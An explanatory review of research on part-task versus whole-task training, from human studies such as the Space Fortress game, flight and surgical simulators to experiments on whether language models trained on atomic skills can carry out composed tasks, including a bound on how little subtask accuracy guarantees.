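These averages are less certain than they would be if they came from 65 independent results. Each study contributed about three comparisons on average, and the analysis treated them all as independent. For example, a study might compare three versions of part training with a single whole-training group. If that group happens to contain unusually quick learners, part training will look worse than it is in all three comparisons, and the analysis will count the same chance difference as three separate results.

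It is also hard to be sure that timing caused the difference, because nobody assigned tasks at random to have overlapping or sequential subtasks, and studies of the two kinds may have differed in other ways. The same meta-analysis found that part training did worse than whole training when an instructor was present (a ratio of 0.85) and better when no instructor was present (1.11). Plott and colleagues did not expect this and speculated that instructors and computers may have given conflicting feedback. The instructor's presence may have caused this difference or only been correlated with something else that did, and the same could be true of timing.

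Still, the results fit the reasoning behind the Naylor-Briggs hypothesis fairly well, since the disadvantage of part training was smaller on harder tasks. But both figures for task difficulty are below the overall average, so the comparison by difficulty must have covered only some of the studies.

### The skill that separate practice leaves out

Part training is usually thought to work less well for simultaneous subtasks because learners get no chance to practise time-sharing, the skill of dividing attention between them. Plott and colleagues, who credit this explanation to Damos and Wickens (1980) and Lintern and Wickens (1991), give the example of looking for targets while driving a vehicle. A learner can become good at driving and at spotting targets on a screen without ever having to decide how long it is safe to look away from the road, because that decision arises only when the two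 are done together. The novice cook who had learned each dish on a separate evening lacked the same kind of skill.

On this account, learners lose nothing by practising sequential subtasks separately, because the whole task never requires them to attend to two at once. This matches the difference in the meta-analysis. It also helps explain its finding that training did well when learners practised the whole task and only shifted their emphasis from one part to another.

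Cognitive load theory explains why part training might help. Working memory can deal with only a little new information at a time, and the theory distinguishes three demands on it. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself, extraneous load comes from distractions or badly designed instruction, and germane load is the effort that goes into learning. If the first two take up most of a learner's working memory, little remains for the third. Part training reduces intrinsic load, so the theory predicts it will help, especially when the task is hard or the learner is a beginner.

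The meta-analysis supports part of this prediction. Part training was less harmful on harder tasks. It was also less harmful for novices by one of the two measures, but experience made no difference by the other. Cognitive load theory alone predicts that part training will usually be better than whole training, but on average it was slightly worse. The loss of time-sharing practice accounts for this. Part training removes little load from an easy task, so that loss should matter more, and the results were worst for easy tasks.

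The combined explanation fits sequential subtasks less well. Practicing them separately should reduce the load without taking away any time-sharing practice, so part training should have a clear advantage, but the meta-analysis found none. Either reducing the load helps less than the theory suggests, or practicing sequential subtasks separately has some other drawback that cancels out the benefit.

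### Driving a robot while looking for tanks

Subtasks performed at the same time may need to be coordinated, or they may mainly compete for attention. A driver changing gear has to coordinate the clutch with the gear lever, because the right movement of one depends on the position of the other. But driving and looking out for a street name compete for attention and otherwise hardly affect each other. McDermott and colleagues noticed that most research on overlapping subtasks had used tasks like changing gear, and designed an experiment with subtasks that mainly compete for attention.

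Thirty-nine people learned to drive a small robot by remote control through a model city, spot toy vehicles along the route and classify each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. They had to watch for vehicles while driving, and could classify a vehicle only after spotting it. Everyone trained in a simulator first. A week later they drove a real robot until they completed a run within five and a half minutes with no collisions, wrong turns or mistakes about the vehicles. Ten people did not manage this in the time available.

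The four groups practised different things beforehand. The collision figures in the table are averages for all participants, while the last two columns cover only the 29 who reached the required standard.

| Practice in the simulator | Practice with the real system before the test | Collisions in first test run | Test runs needed | Minutes driving the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | Subtasks | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
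| Subtasks | None | 9.1 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Subtasks, then whole task | None | 4.0 | 5.3 | 16.9 |
| Whole task | None | 4.6 | 3.4 | 10.9 |

The three groups that went straight from the simulator to the test did not differ significantly, but with only nine or ten people in each group, the study could detect only large differences. The group that had practised only subtasks in the simulator had the most collisions, as the time-sharing account predicts. It also spent longer in the simulator than the whole-task group, about 35 minutes against 24.

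The group that practised subtasks again on the day of the test did best on all three measures, although only some of the differences were statistically significant. Its extra practice took about 14 minutes, with less than two spent driving the robot and the rest spent spotting and identifying vehicles on a screen. McDermott and colleagues suggest that these people had largely learned to drive the robot before the first run and could use the run to learn how to divide their attention, while the others had to learn both at once.

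A simpler explanation is that this group might have had fewer collisions because they were used to the real robot's controller, which differed from the simulator's and which no other group had used before the test. They had also practised that day, while everyone else had gone a week without practice. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needed a group that practised the whole task with the real robot. Without one, the experiment shows that a little practice on subtasks was better than none, but not that it was better than the same amount of practice on the whole task. The experiment is also not entirely separate evidence from the meta-analyses, because Plott and colleagues write that they added the results of their project's experiments to them.

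The result suggests that time-sharing may be quick to learn when subtasks only compete for attention and the learner already knows each one. If so, some of the disadvantage found in the meta-analysis may be temporary, limited to the first few attempts at the whole task. The undergraduates in Stammers's tracking experiment similarly lost their disadvantage with further practice. A temporary disadvantage still matters a great deal if the first attempt at the whole task is a real landing.

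### Testing straight away, or weeks later

Most of these studies tested people soon after training, and the answer may be different later. Proctor and colleagues (2013), in *Better Retention of Skill Operating a Simulated Hydraulic Excavator*, found that people retained the skill better after part training than after whole training. Few other studies could have detected such a difference. According to *Part-Task Training versus Whole-Task Training for Simple versus Complex Tasks*, most have measured either immediate performance or retention after about a week at most.

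Research on medical training weakly suggests the same pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* (Sattelmayer, Elsig and colleagues, 2016) found three small randomised trials that compared part and whole practice. In two, trainees learned to fix a metal plate to an artificial bone. In the third, junior doctors rehearsed placing a stent in a neck artery.

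On tests given immediately after practice, whole practice did better than part practice by 0.43 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.43 to 1.29, so the trials are compatible with anything from a moderate advantage for part practice to a very large one for whole practice. One of the bone-plating trials also tested its trainees on a cadaver bone a week later, and part practice did better by 0.44 standard deviations, with an even wider interval. Sattelmayer and colleagues rated all three trials as having a high risk of bias, partly because learners and teachers knew who was getting which training.

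If the better method on the first test turned out to be the worse one on a later test, an instructor who tested people only on the last day of the course would choose the wrong method. The excavator study is currently the main reason to take this possibility seriously, and the medical results could easily be due to chance.

### When one step changes the next

Healy, Kole and Bourne (2014), in *Training principles to advance expertise*, recommend part training for tasks with sequential parts and advise against it for tasks with simultaneous ones. The advice about simultaneous parts has reasonable support. For sequential parts, the meta-analysis shows only that separate practice does no harm on average. That can be reason enough to use it when it is cheaper or safer than practising the whole task, but the average includes cases where it went well and may include others where it did not.

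Backward chaining went badly in an experiment on ear surgery. Andersen, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of implementing cognitive load theory-based design principles in virtual reality*, taught 18 medical students to drill away the bone behind the ear in a simulator without damaging nearby structures such as the facial nerve. The control group spent an hour following a guide to the whole procedure, working from the surface inwards. The other group spent the hour studying worked examples of parts of the procedure and completing partly finished examples, in a backward chain like the one in the carrier-landing experiment. Everyone then did the complete procedure twice.

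Andersen and colleagues expected this design to reduce cognitive load, which they measured by having students press a key whenever a box on the screen changed colour. They reasoned that people respond more slowly when the main task is taking up their attention. Students in the control group reacted 41% more slowly during the two procedures than at rest, and those in the backward-chaining group reacted 52% more slowly. Experts who didn't know which group a student belonged to scored the finished work out of 26, giving the control group an average of 15.4 and the backward-chaining group 13.0. The gap was 3.3 points on the first procedure and 1.6 on the second, so it may have been narrowing.

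Because one group received both worked examples and part practice, the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm. Andersen and colleagues think the students may have struggled to combine parts that were closely related. This explanation suggests that timing isn't all that matters, since the parts were done one after another. When drilling bone, each step limits the next. A student who removes too little near the surface has less room to see and work further in, and one who practiced on a well-started bone may never have had to deal with that.

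The carrier-landing students faced a similar problem each time their starting point moved back, and their scores got worse before they improved. They then had dozens of attempts at recovering from their own earlier errors, while the surgical students had only an hour for all their training. This might explain why backward chaining worked for the carrier-landing students but not for the surgical students, although the tasks differ in too many ways for us to be confident.

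Sequential subtasks can depend on one another because each starts from the state in which the previous one left the work. Learners who always begin a subtask from a good starting point get no practice with the situations that their own mistakes will create. In a written mathematical solution, for example, a wrong result in the second line is still there when the writer reaches the tenth. Someone who has only practised continuing from correct lines has had no practice at noticing such an error.

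## How can people practise parts without losing the whole?

Practising subtasks separately leaves out some of what the whole task requires, such as dividing attention and recovering from one's own earlier mistakes. But a beginner who starts with the whole task may be too overwhelmed to learn much. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded a programme to find out which kinds of practice work best for complex skills. The researchers used a purpose-built video game, Space Fortress, to try different methods on the same task.

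### A game whose parts get in each other's way

The player flies a ship around a fortress in the middle of the screen. As Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink (2002) explain in *Transfer between training of part-tasks in complex skill training*, the ship keeps drifting until the player turns it and fires the engine, which beginners find unintuitive. To destroy the fortress, the player has to hit it ten times, with at least 250 milliseconds between hits, and then fire two shots less than 250 milliseconds apart. The fortress fires back, and every fourth hit on the ship returns it to its starting position and cancels the player's hits on the fortress.

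Meanwhile, mines appear and chase the ship, and shots at the fortress have no effect while a mine is on the screen. Before each five-minute block, the player memorises three letters that identify the harder mines. To destroy one of these, the player must press a button twice, 250 to 400 milliseconds apart, before shooting it. Missiles are limited, but the player can get more by watching a stream of symbols and clicking when a dollar sign appears twice in a row.

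Players must divide their time as well as their attention among these subtasks. Even perfect shooting takes more than two seconds to destroy the fortress, and a new mine appears four seconds after the last one disappears. The timing rules are also easy to confuse, because two presses fast enough to finish off the fortress are too fast to identify a mine. According to *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex video game*, the score also depends on keeping the ship within a set area and speed range, so players can lose points by dodging a mine.

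In *Functional Connectivity Within the Fronto-Parietal Network Predicts Complex Task Performance*, players destroyed 16.6 fortresses on average when that was their only job, but 7.3 when they also had to deal with mines and bonuses. Their average total score fell only from 3,697 to 3,373, because they earned points from the other subtasks. Playing well therefore includes deciding how much of one subtask to give up for another, and players don't have to make that decision when they practise a subtask alone.

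### Exercises first, or the whole game throughout

Frederiksen and White (1989) developed the hierarchical regime, in which learners do a series of simpler exercises before they play the full game. The exercises come from an analysis of what good play requires, and each is meant to develop one element of a good strategy. In one exercise, learners fly the ship and attack the fortress with no mines on the screen.

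Gopher, Weil and Siegel (1989) had learners play the full game from the start, while the instructor asked them to concentrate first on controlling the ship, then on the mines, then on the bonuses. This is called emphasis-change training or, by some later researchers, variable-priority training. Goettl and Shute (1996) explain in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique* that Gopher and colleagues thought of a complex skill as a set of responses coordinated by higher-level strategies, so learners need to practise the coordination too. Someone who concentrates on the mines still has to fly the ship, and finds out what happens when they neglect it.

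Fabiani and colleagues, in *The Training of Complex Task Performance*, compared these two regimes with ordinary practice of the whole game. They trained 33 people and measured how fast they learned, how well they played in the end, and how much their play suffered when they had to do other tasks at the same time. The hierarchical group played best, followed by the emphasis-change group and then the group that had simply played the game. But the emphasis-change group's play suffered least from the added tasks.

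An instructor who tested people only on the game would therefore have chosen the hierarchical regime, while one who expected them to play while doing something else might have chosen emphasis change. One likely explanation is that the emphasis-change group had spent its training shifting attention within a crowded task, so an extra task called for a skill they had already practised. The hierarchical group may have learned a better way to play that needed their full attention. With about eleven people per regime, the exact ranking is uncertain. A group with higher scores also has more points to lose, so the comparison depends partly on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage.

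### Bad habits and fragile skills

Interference can mean that a habit learned in practice, such as stirring the sauce constantly, harms a cook's performance of the whole task. It can also mean that a second activity disrupts a skill someone already has, as when a cook who makes an excellent dinner alone burns the sauce once a guest starts talking.

Mané, Adams and Donchin (1989), in *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill*, found interference of the first kind when people practised a slower version of Space Fortress. Mané had described the design in a 1985 dissertation of the same name. One group practised four subtasks before playing the whole game. Two groups played the whole game with its hostile elements slowed down, then gradually sped up as each player improved. A control group played at normal speed throughout.

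The group that practised subtasks did best. Only one of the two slowed groups did better than the control group. Mané and colleagues found negative transfer from the slow version to the fast one, and suggested that this might be why slowing the game had no clear advantage. Slowing the mines keeps the rules the same but changes the timing of almost everything the player should do. For example, a player used to slow mines might learn to finish shooting at the fortress before dealing with a mine, which would be too late at full speed.

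Simplifying a task can teach a version of it that the learner later has to unlearn. Plott and colleagues found that making a task harder on a fixed schedule lowered performance on the final task by 23%. Adjusting the difficulty to each learner's performance worked 36% better than a fixed schedule. But Mané's slowed games also adjusted to the player, so adjusting the difficulty doesn't always solve the problem.

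How well people perform a skill while doing something else depends on when they practised as well as what they practised. *Spaced cognitive training promotes training transfer* describes an experiment by Shebilske and colleagues in which students practised the game Space Fortress for ten hours, spread over either two days or ten. The ten-day group learned and retained the game better, and their play suffered less when they had to do a tapping task at the same time. Both groups had practised the whole game throughout, so a second task can disrupt a skill even when the learner has always practised the whole task.

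### Moving the emphasis around

The meta-analysis by Plott and colleagues found part-task training slightly worse than whole-task training on average, but it found much better results for variable-priority training. Scores were 27% higher than with training at fixed difficulty (a transfer ratio of 1.27), and Hedges' g was +0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with variable priorities would beat about 77% of the comparison group. Plott and colleagues attribute this to keeping the whole task intact while directing the learner to one aspect at a time.

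An instructor can also combine this method with separate practice of the parts. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy* (2015), Lee, Boot and colleagues trained 50 young adults on Space Fortress for 30 hours. Half tried to get the highest total score. The other half practised subtasks for the first 70 minutes of each of the first five sessions and spent the rest of their practice on the full game with changing priorities. Every session began and ended with three ordinary games, so this group played the whole game from the first day.

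The combined regime led to larger gains. Scores on a reasoning test taken before training had a correlation of 0.41 with improvement among people who only played for the total score, but −0.02 among those in the combined regime. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who reason well can work out for themselves how to practise a complicated game, while others benefit from being told.

The combined group received more instruction as well as a different kind of practice, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subtasks from that of changing priorities. In an earlier paper on the same training, Lee and colleagues (2012) found that the advantage did not transfer to untrained tasks. People seem to have learned to coordinate the subtasks of this particular game rather than subtasks in general. More encouragingly, Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994) found that Israeli Air Force cadets who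 had played the game flew better than those who had not.

### Finding the parts that matter

Goettl and Shute describe four difficulties with part-task training. Even a good mixture of part and whole practice wastes time if the instructor picks the wrong parts. The important subtasks may also change as the learner improves, because actions that at first take thought become automatic. Learners differ in ability, so training that suits one may not work for another. Finally, subtasks interact in the whole task, so skill may depend on how people organise them.

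Goettl and Shute illustrate this last difficulty with an experiment by Salthouse and Prill (1983) on predicting where trajectories would intersect. People who were good at the task were not much better at its separate steps than people who were bad at it. The better performers appeared to go through the steps repeatedly, while the others went through them once. More practice on each step would have trained the weaker performers in something they could already do.

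Goettl and Shute tested a method for finding the important subtasks, called backward transfer. People practise the whole task, and researchers measure whether their performance on the subtasks improves, the reverse of the usual experiment. If it does, the whole task presumably uses the skills in those subtasks.

Goettl and Shute's whole task was a slalom in a desktop flight simulator, in which people steered through as many gates in the sky as they could in three minutes. The researchers divided it into 19 subtasks, from levelling the aircraft to finding a gate on a map and flying through it. On the first day, half of the 78 people who finished the first experiment practised the slalom and half practised the subtasks. Everyone flew the slalom on the second day and did the subtasks on the third.

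In the first block of easy courses on the second day, the subtask group made it through 10.13 gates on average and the slalom group 14.07. The slalom group had averaged 4.71 when it began training. Subtask practice had therefore produced 58% of the improvement that slalom practice had:

(10.13 − 4.71) ÷ (14.07 − 4.71) = 0.58

The next table compares people who had practised the slalom with people doing the subtasks for the first time. Scores are out of 100, and the last column gives the difference as a share of the room for improvement.

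| Kind of subtask | New to the subtasks | After slalom practice | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying through one gate | 68.6 | 88.4 | 63% |
| Rolling to a given angle | 41.7 | 61.9 | 35% |
| Finding a gate on the map | 35.1 | 40.8 | 9% |
| Returning to level flight | 83.9 | 83.1 | −5% |
| Changing heading or altitude | 77.3 | 76.1 | −5% |

Slalom practice made people much better at flying through single gates but hardly improved most of the other skills. The subtask group had spent much of its day practising those other skills. This weak backward transfer doesn't show that the exercises were useless, though. People with better spatial ability did better at both the slalom and the map exercises, so finding gates on the map may matter but be hard to improve by practice.

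A second experiment, which 119 people completed, tested whether choosing better subtasks would help. One group practised mainly flying through single gates, another practised heading, altitude and map-finding, and a third flew the slalom. After three hours of training, everyone flew the slalom. These are the percentages of gates they made on the easy courses, adjusted for differences before training:

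| Training | First block of tests | Second block of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Single gates | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| Heading, altitude and map | 49.8 | 57.0 |

The single-gate group started behind the slalom group but caught up within about half an hour. Goettl and Shute concluded that the two kinds of practice were equally effective. By the last block, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The kind of training never made a significant difference on the difficult courses.

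Flying through one gate is a very short slalom, since the pilot has to aim, turn and climb or dive together. It is therefore a good candidate for one of the "natural" subunits that Newell and colleagues recommended. An instructor can use backward transfer to look for such units before training anyone on them, but only if some people have already practised the whole task and the instructor can measure their performance on the subtasks.

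Choosing the wrong subtasks did the most harm to the people whom part training was supposed to help. On the difficult courses in the first experiment, people with low spatial ability made 37% of the gates after subtask practice and 50% after slalom practice. People with high spatial ability did about equally well either way. In the second experiment, people with high spatial ability still made more of the gates, but the effect of the training method no longer depended significantly on ability. Lee and colleagues' regime helped even out differences in ability, perhaps because it kept returning people to the whole game, where they had a chance to see what each exercise was for.

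### When to switch to the whole

Psychologists disagree about when a learner should first try the whole task. According to Goettl and Shute, the theory of Singley and Anderson (1989) implies that learners should try it early, because they turn facts about a task into automatic procedures, and those procedures may not fit the whole task if they have no experience of it. Schneider and Detweiler (1988) preferred to wait until the learner could do the subtasks reliably, because combining subtasks requires adjusting each one, which is hard while it is still changing. An experiment by Carlson, Khoo and Elliott (1990) supported waiting. Goettl and Shute avoided the choice by giving everyone a few slalom runs before training began.

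Roessingh and colleagues tried to calculate the best time to switch. Suppose a learner has T sessions in total and spends the first p of them on a subtask. Without any subtask practice, performance on the whole task improves by a points per session. Each session on the subtask makes later learning of the whole task faster by a further b points per session. If S is a constant for any immediate effect of the subtask practice, final performance is:

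S + (a + b × p) × (T − p)

More time on the subtask increases the first bracket, which is how fast the learner will improve on the whole task, but reduces the second, which is how many sessions are left in which to improve. The best compromise is:

p = ½ × (T − a/b)

As long as a and b are both positive, p is less than half of T, so under this model a learner should spend more than half of the time on the whole task.

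To test the model, Roessingh and colleagues had twelve male students play Space Fortress for 16 hours over 24 sessions. Six played the full game throughout. The others began with Frederiksen and White's exercise without mines, then switched to the full game after about 100, 200 or 600 minutes, two at each time. From the number of fortresses destroyed per session, the researchers estimated a as 7.3 and b as 5.2, so the best time to switch was after 11.3 sessions, or 47% of the training.

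This figure is weakly supported. The estimate of b comes from six people, none of whom switched anywhere near the supposed best time of about 450 minutes. Leaving S aside, the fitted values imply that someone who switched then would destroy about 840 fortresses in the final 40-minute session, or one every three seconds. That is barely possible under the rules, even if no mines appeared. For people who played the full game throughout, the model predicts only about 175. The limit of one half also depends on S staying the same however long people practise the subtask. If longer practice raised their starting level on the whole task enough, the best time to switch could be later than halfway.

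The results suggest switching earlier. Subtask practice seemed to help most when people moved to the full game after 100 or 200 minutes, roughly a tenth or a fifth of their training. In Lee and colleagues' successful regime, subtasks also took up about a fifth of the time, although they were mixed with whole games. Neither experiment was designed to find the best proportion, but both give some reason to keep separate practice short and early.

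### Starting with simple wholes

A course that teaches a profession needs a way to arrange many tasks over months or years. *Designing Instruction for Complex Learning* describes a shift in education from breaking a subject into separate learning objectives towards organising a course around complete tasks. Jeroen van Merriënboer developed a detailed version of this approach, called the four-component instructional design model.

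The model's first component is a series of whole tasks, ordered from simple to complex, with help that decreases as the learner improves. The second is background information for the parts of a task that require judgement, such as how experts think about a problem. The third is instructions for the routine parts, given when the learner needs them. The fourth is part-task practice, which is only for routine elements that have to become automatic and begins only after the learner has met them within a whole task.

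In a course on searching a research database, a student's first task might be to find the main papers on a narrow topic where everyone uses the same terms. Later tasks could involve broader topics and inconsistent terms, but in every task the student would choose the search terms, run the search and judge the results. If the student kept making mistakes with the commands that combine terms, a short drill on those commands would make sense. It would not make sense to spend a separate month on choosing terms, because a student learns whether the terms were good by looking at what the search finds.

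This order avoids a single switch from parts to the whole, since the learner starts with a whole task and leaves it only for short drills. But the simple tasks must teach the right habits, and an easier version can teach the wrong ones, as Mané's slowed games did. For Space Fortress, a game with fewer mines would probably be a better first task than one with slow mines, because the player would learn to deal with each mine at the speed the full game requires.

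## Does a language model trained on subtasks learn the whole task?

People who learned Space Fortress by parts also played the full game during training. With a language model, researchers can leave the whole task out of training and then test the model on it. This closely resembles the situation of an overseer who can give reliable feedback only on subtasks. Researchers can also compare training methods more cleanly than they can with people, because identical copies of a model can be trained differently.

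In these experiments, an atomic task uses one skill once, while a composed task requires using skills several times, with later uses depending on the results of earlier ones. Models trained only on atomic tasks mostly did badly on composed tasks. However, nearly all of these models were small, and the result depends a good deal on what else they had been trained on.

### Practising one operation at a time

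In September 2026, computer scientists reported training three small language models to update data structures, the ways a program stores information. One of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The simplest data structure was an array, or ordered list. Inserting 7 at position 1 of [4, 9, 2] gives [4, 7, 9, 2], because programmers count positions from 0. Deleting the item at position 3 then gives [4, 7, 9].

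A single insertion or deletion is an atomic task. The composed task is to carry out a series of insertions and deletions and give the final array. The researchers built similar tasks from four other structures, including search trees and heaps, where each insertion or deletion can rearrange what is already stored.

The models learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored 1 if its final result was right and 0 otherwise. Some copies of the models trained on atomic tasks and others on composed tasks. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For a composed task, length is both the number of starting items and the number of operations, so a model trained on at most ten operations in a row might have to perform thirty.

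The composed tasks differed in how their steps depended on one another:

| Kind of dependence | Example | What atomic practice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one skill | Making many insertions in a row | Staying accurate over a long series |
| Switching skills | Mixing insertions with deletions | Using one skill on what another has just produced |
| Merging branches | Working out two halves of a problem, then combining them | Choosing what to do next, and combining results from separate branches |

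To study merging, the researchers had models build segment trees. A segment tree repeatedly cuts a list in half, summarises each piece, then combines the summaries. Each summary includes the highest total of any run of neighbouring numbers. In the list −1, 3, 4, −2, the best run in the left half is 3 and the best in the right half is 4, but the best run in the whole list is 3, 4, which crosses the cut and totals 7.

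The best run in each half isn't enough to find this answer. In the list 3, −1, −2, 4, the halves also have best runs of 3 and 4, but the best total for the whole list is 4. So each piece's summary must also record the best run that touches each end of the piece. Someone who checked only whether each half's best run was correct would approve both halves of both lists, but couldn't tell that the lists have different answers.

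Atomic training did not reliably help with composed tasks. Tasks became harder as the number of skill switches rose, and models with atomic training collapsed in performance on tasks with merging branches. Composed training worked much better on composed tasks, including longer ones, and also transferred to atomic tasks. If the three kinds of dependence count as increasing task organisation, these results broadly fit the Naylor-Briggs hypothesis that highly organised tasks call for whole-task training.

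Composed training also had limits. Models that had practised building ordinary search trees improved only slightly at building trees of points with two coordinates. That task requires splitting points along a chosen dimension, which they had not practised, and training directly on the task worked far better. The gains were also modest when the original problems were retold as stories about booking clinic appointments or travelling between planets. As people did with Space Fortress, the models had apparently learned to combine these particular skills rather than skills in general.

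The training was also brief, with 30 updates of 128 questions each. Longer atomic training might have transferred better, but it would not have exposed the model to the kinds of situations that atomic tasks leave out.

A small pilot used a more practical task, turning a user's request into function calls that a program can execute. The atomic training set had 300 requests that each needed one call. The composed training set had 150 requests that needed several calls to one function, such as getting the weather for several cities, and 150 that needed calls to several functions. On a test with 100 requests of each kind, training on the composed set led to good performance on both atomic and composed requests, while training on the atomic set generalised poorly to composed ones.

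This is weaker evidence about dependence, since looking up the weather in Paris doesn't depend on the result for Rome. A model that has practised only single-call requests may just have learned to stop after one call. That would still be a failure of transfer, but a much simpler one than failing to combine two branches of a tree.

### How much a score on subtasks can guarantee

The researchers also worked out what accuracy on atomic tasks can guarantee about composed ones. At each step of a composed task, the model faces a situation, made up of the operations it could perform next and their inputs. Atomic training contains such situations too, but perhaps in very different proportions.

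For a situation c, let q(c) be its share of atomic training and e(c) the chance that the model gets it wrong. The atomic error is the average of e(c), weighted by q(c). Let n(c) be the average number of times c comes up in a composed task if the model has made no earlier mistakes. The coverage factor, C, is the largest value of n(c) ÷ q(c). It is large when the composed task often requires something that was rare in atomic training.

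The composed task can fail only if the model makes a mistake somewhere, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of n(c) × e(c) over all situations. Since n(c) is never more than C × q(c):

P(failure) ≤ Σ n(c) × e(c) ≤ C × Σ q(c) × e(c) = C × atomic error

Suppose a composed task has ten steps, five of which are skill switches. Suppose also that switches make up 1% of atomic training, and that the model errs on 2% of switches and nowhere else. For simplicity, assume all switches are alike and errors are independent.

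- **Atomic error:** 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.
- **What the atomic error suggests:** over ten steps, about 10 × 0.02% = 0.2% failure.
- **Actual failure:** the model has to get all five switches right, so it fails 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of the time.
- **The bound:** the coverage factor is 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500, and 500 × 0.02% = 10%.

The model fails the composed task almost fifty times as often as one would expect from its score on atomic tasks. The score is accurate, but it mostly covers atomic tasks the model never gets wrong. The one it sometimes gets wrong makes up half of the composed task.

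If switches made up half of the atomic tasks and the model still erred on 2% of the switches, the atomic error would be 1%, the coverage factor 10, and the bound still 10%. The model would be no more reliable, but an overseer who multiplied its atomic error by ten would now get a realistic warning. In practice, more training on switches would probably lower the 2% error rate as well.

Matching the proportions in this way is the best that atomic training can do, because it reduces the coverage factor to its minimum, the number of steps. The researchers gave an extreme example in which a model inserts the numbers from 1 up to some limit into an empty list. Suppose the limit is 100, the atomic test includes each insertion equally often, and the model gets only the last one wrong. It then scores 99% on the atomic test but fails the composed task every time.

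A model that gets every atomic task right may still fail at a task with branches that later merge. While both branches are unfinished, the model has to choose which to work on next, and it could choose badly. An atomic task never presents this choice because it contains only one operation. Since the situation never appears in atomic training, no finite coverage factor exists and the bound no longer applies.

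Merging is a single operation, and a model can practise it by combining two supplied summaries. But if those summaries always come from short lists, training may include few of the combinations that arise in a large tree, which raises the coverage factor. Some situations also never arise in atomic practice, because they require the model to choose between branches.

When the coverage factor is large, a good score on atomic tasks guarantees little about the whole task, though the model may still generalise well to situations it has rarely or never met. The bound optimistically assumes that the model is as reliable in a situation halfway through a long task as it is when that situation occurs alone. Anything like the human difficulty with time-sharing, or a tendency to lose track of a long problem, would add further errors.

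Training on composed tasks transfers to atomic tasks more easily than the reverse, because errors can't accumulate in a single step. If a task has a single starting point, its first step is an atomic task. If a mistake in that step always ruins the final answer, a model that gets 95% of composed tasks right must get at least 95% of their first steps right. This argument covers only situations that occur at the start of a task. It also doesn't apply to a model that repairs its early mistakes, which could do well on the whole task while still making them.

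### Moving a chess piece by way of a diagram

In the data-structure tasks, the model could reach the answer by any method. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed sequence of steps, each using the previous step's output as its input. Chess players can write a position in FEN, a single line of letters and numbers, or as an eight-by-eight grid of characters. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B gave the correct position after a move 47.4% of the time with grids and 3.9% of the time with FEN. A sensible approach to a FEN position is therefore to convert it to a grid, make the move there, and convert the result back.

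Kim and colleagues identified four sub-skills: converting FEN to a grid, converting a grid to FEN, making a move on a grid, and making a move directly in FEN. The three-step approach needs only the first three. They trained one version of the model on the three steps separately and another on the complete sequence. In a related experiment, they trained the model to make moves in each format, then added examples of the complete sequence.

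| Training | Final positions entirely correct | Average share of rows correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sequence | 91.2% | 98.1% |
| Three steps separately, using the same positions | 0.3% | 64.4% |
| Three steps separately, using different positions | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| Moves in FEN and moves on grids | 1.6% | 64.7% |
| Moves in both formats, plus the complete sequence | 91.7% | 98.2% |

Getting 64% of the rows right is worse than a model would do by ignoring the move and copying the original position. A chess move changes at most two of the eight rows, so copying would get at least 75% of them right.

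The model that had practised moves in both formats gave the right position 74.1% of the time when it worked in FEN throughout, but only 1.6% of the time when it had to go through a grid. It could often reach the answer directly but could not combine its two skills in the required order. Adding examples of the complete sequence to the training data fixed this and also improved performance on the two separate tasks, as composed training did in the data-structure experiments.

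These scores do not show whether the model made errors in the conversions or did not recognise that the task required all three steps. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of this size.

Practice on subtasks still helped when added to practice on the whole task, which in the main part of the study was choosing the best move. After training on 100,000 best-move examples with grids, the larger Qwen3-14B chose the best move 20.6% of the time. Adding 200,000 examples about legal moves and their results raised this to 22.6%, about the same as the 22.2% it reached after training on 300,000 best-move examples. Copying rows of the board and counting pieces helped less, so the choice of subtasks mattered, as it did for the people who practised steering through gates in a flight simulator.

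*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that models generalised best when they learned the atomic skills first and then did reinforcement learning on composed tasks. Reinforcement learning on atomic skills alone did not necessarily help with composed tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that practising atomic skills alone did not teach models to compose them (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*). For an overseer, training on subtasks is therefore a promising way to supplement limited feedback on the whole task, but a much less promising replacement for it.

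Robots show a similar gap. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) tested models that control robot arms, first on atomic skills and then on combinations they had not trained on. One model, Pi0.5, scored 83.3% on atomic skills with one robot and 79.5% with another, but completed only 15.8% and 16.7% of the combined tasks. The paper's analysis indicates that weak atomic skills explain only part of this gap, although small errors can add up to a drop of this size. Ten independent skills that each work 83.3% of the time will all work only about 16% of the time. The robots often completed some steps without finishing the task.

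### When examples of the subtasks get in the way

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how well 12 openly available models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, combine tasks learned this way. In one of the nine composed tasks, a star before a pair of words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash after the pair means "swap them", so the answer to "* Hot Tall #" is "Short Cold". The models saw examples with only a star, with only a hash, and with both, but no explanation of the symbols.

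More examples of the composed task improved the models' answers, but more examples of the atomic tasks generally made them worse. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each atomic task rose from 2 to 30.

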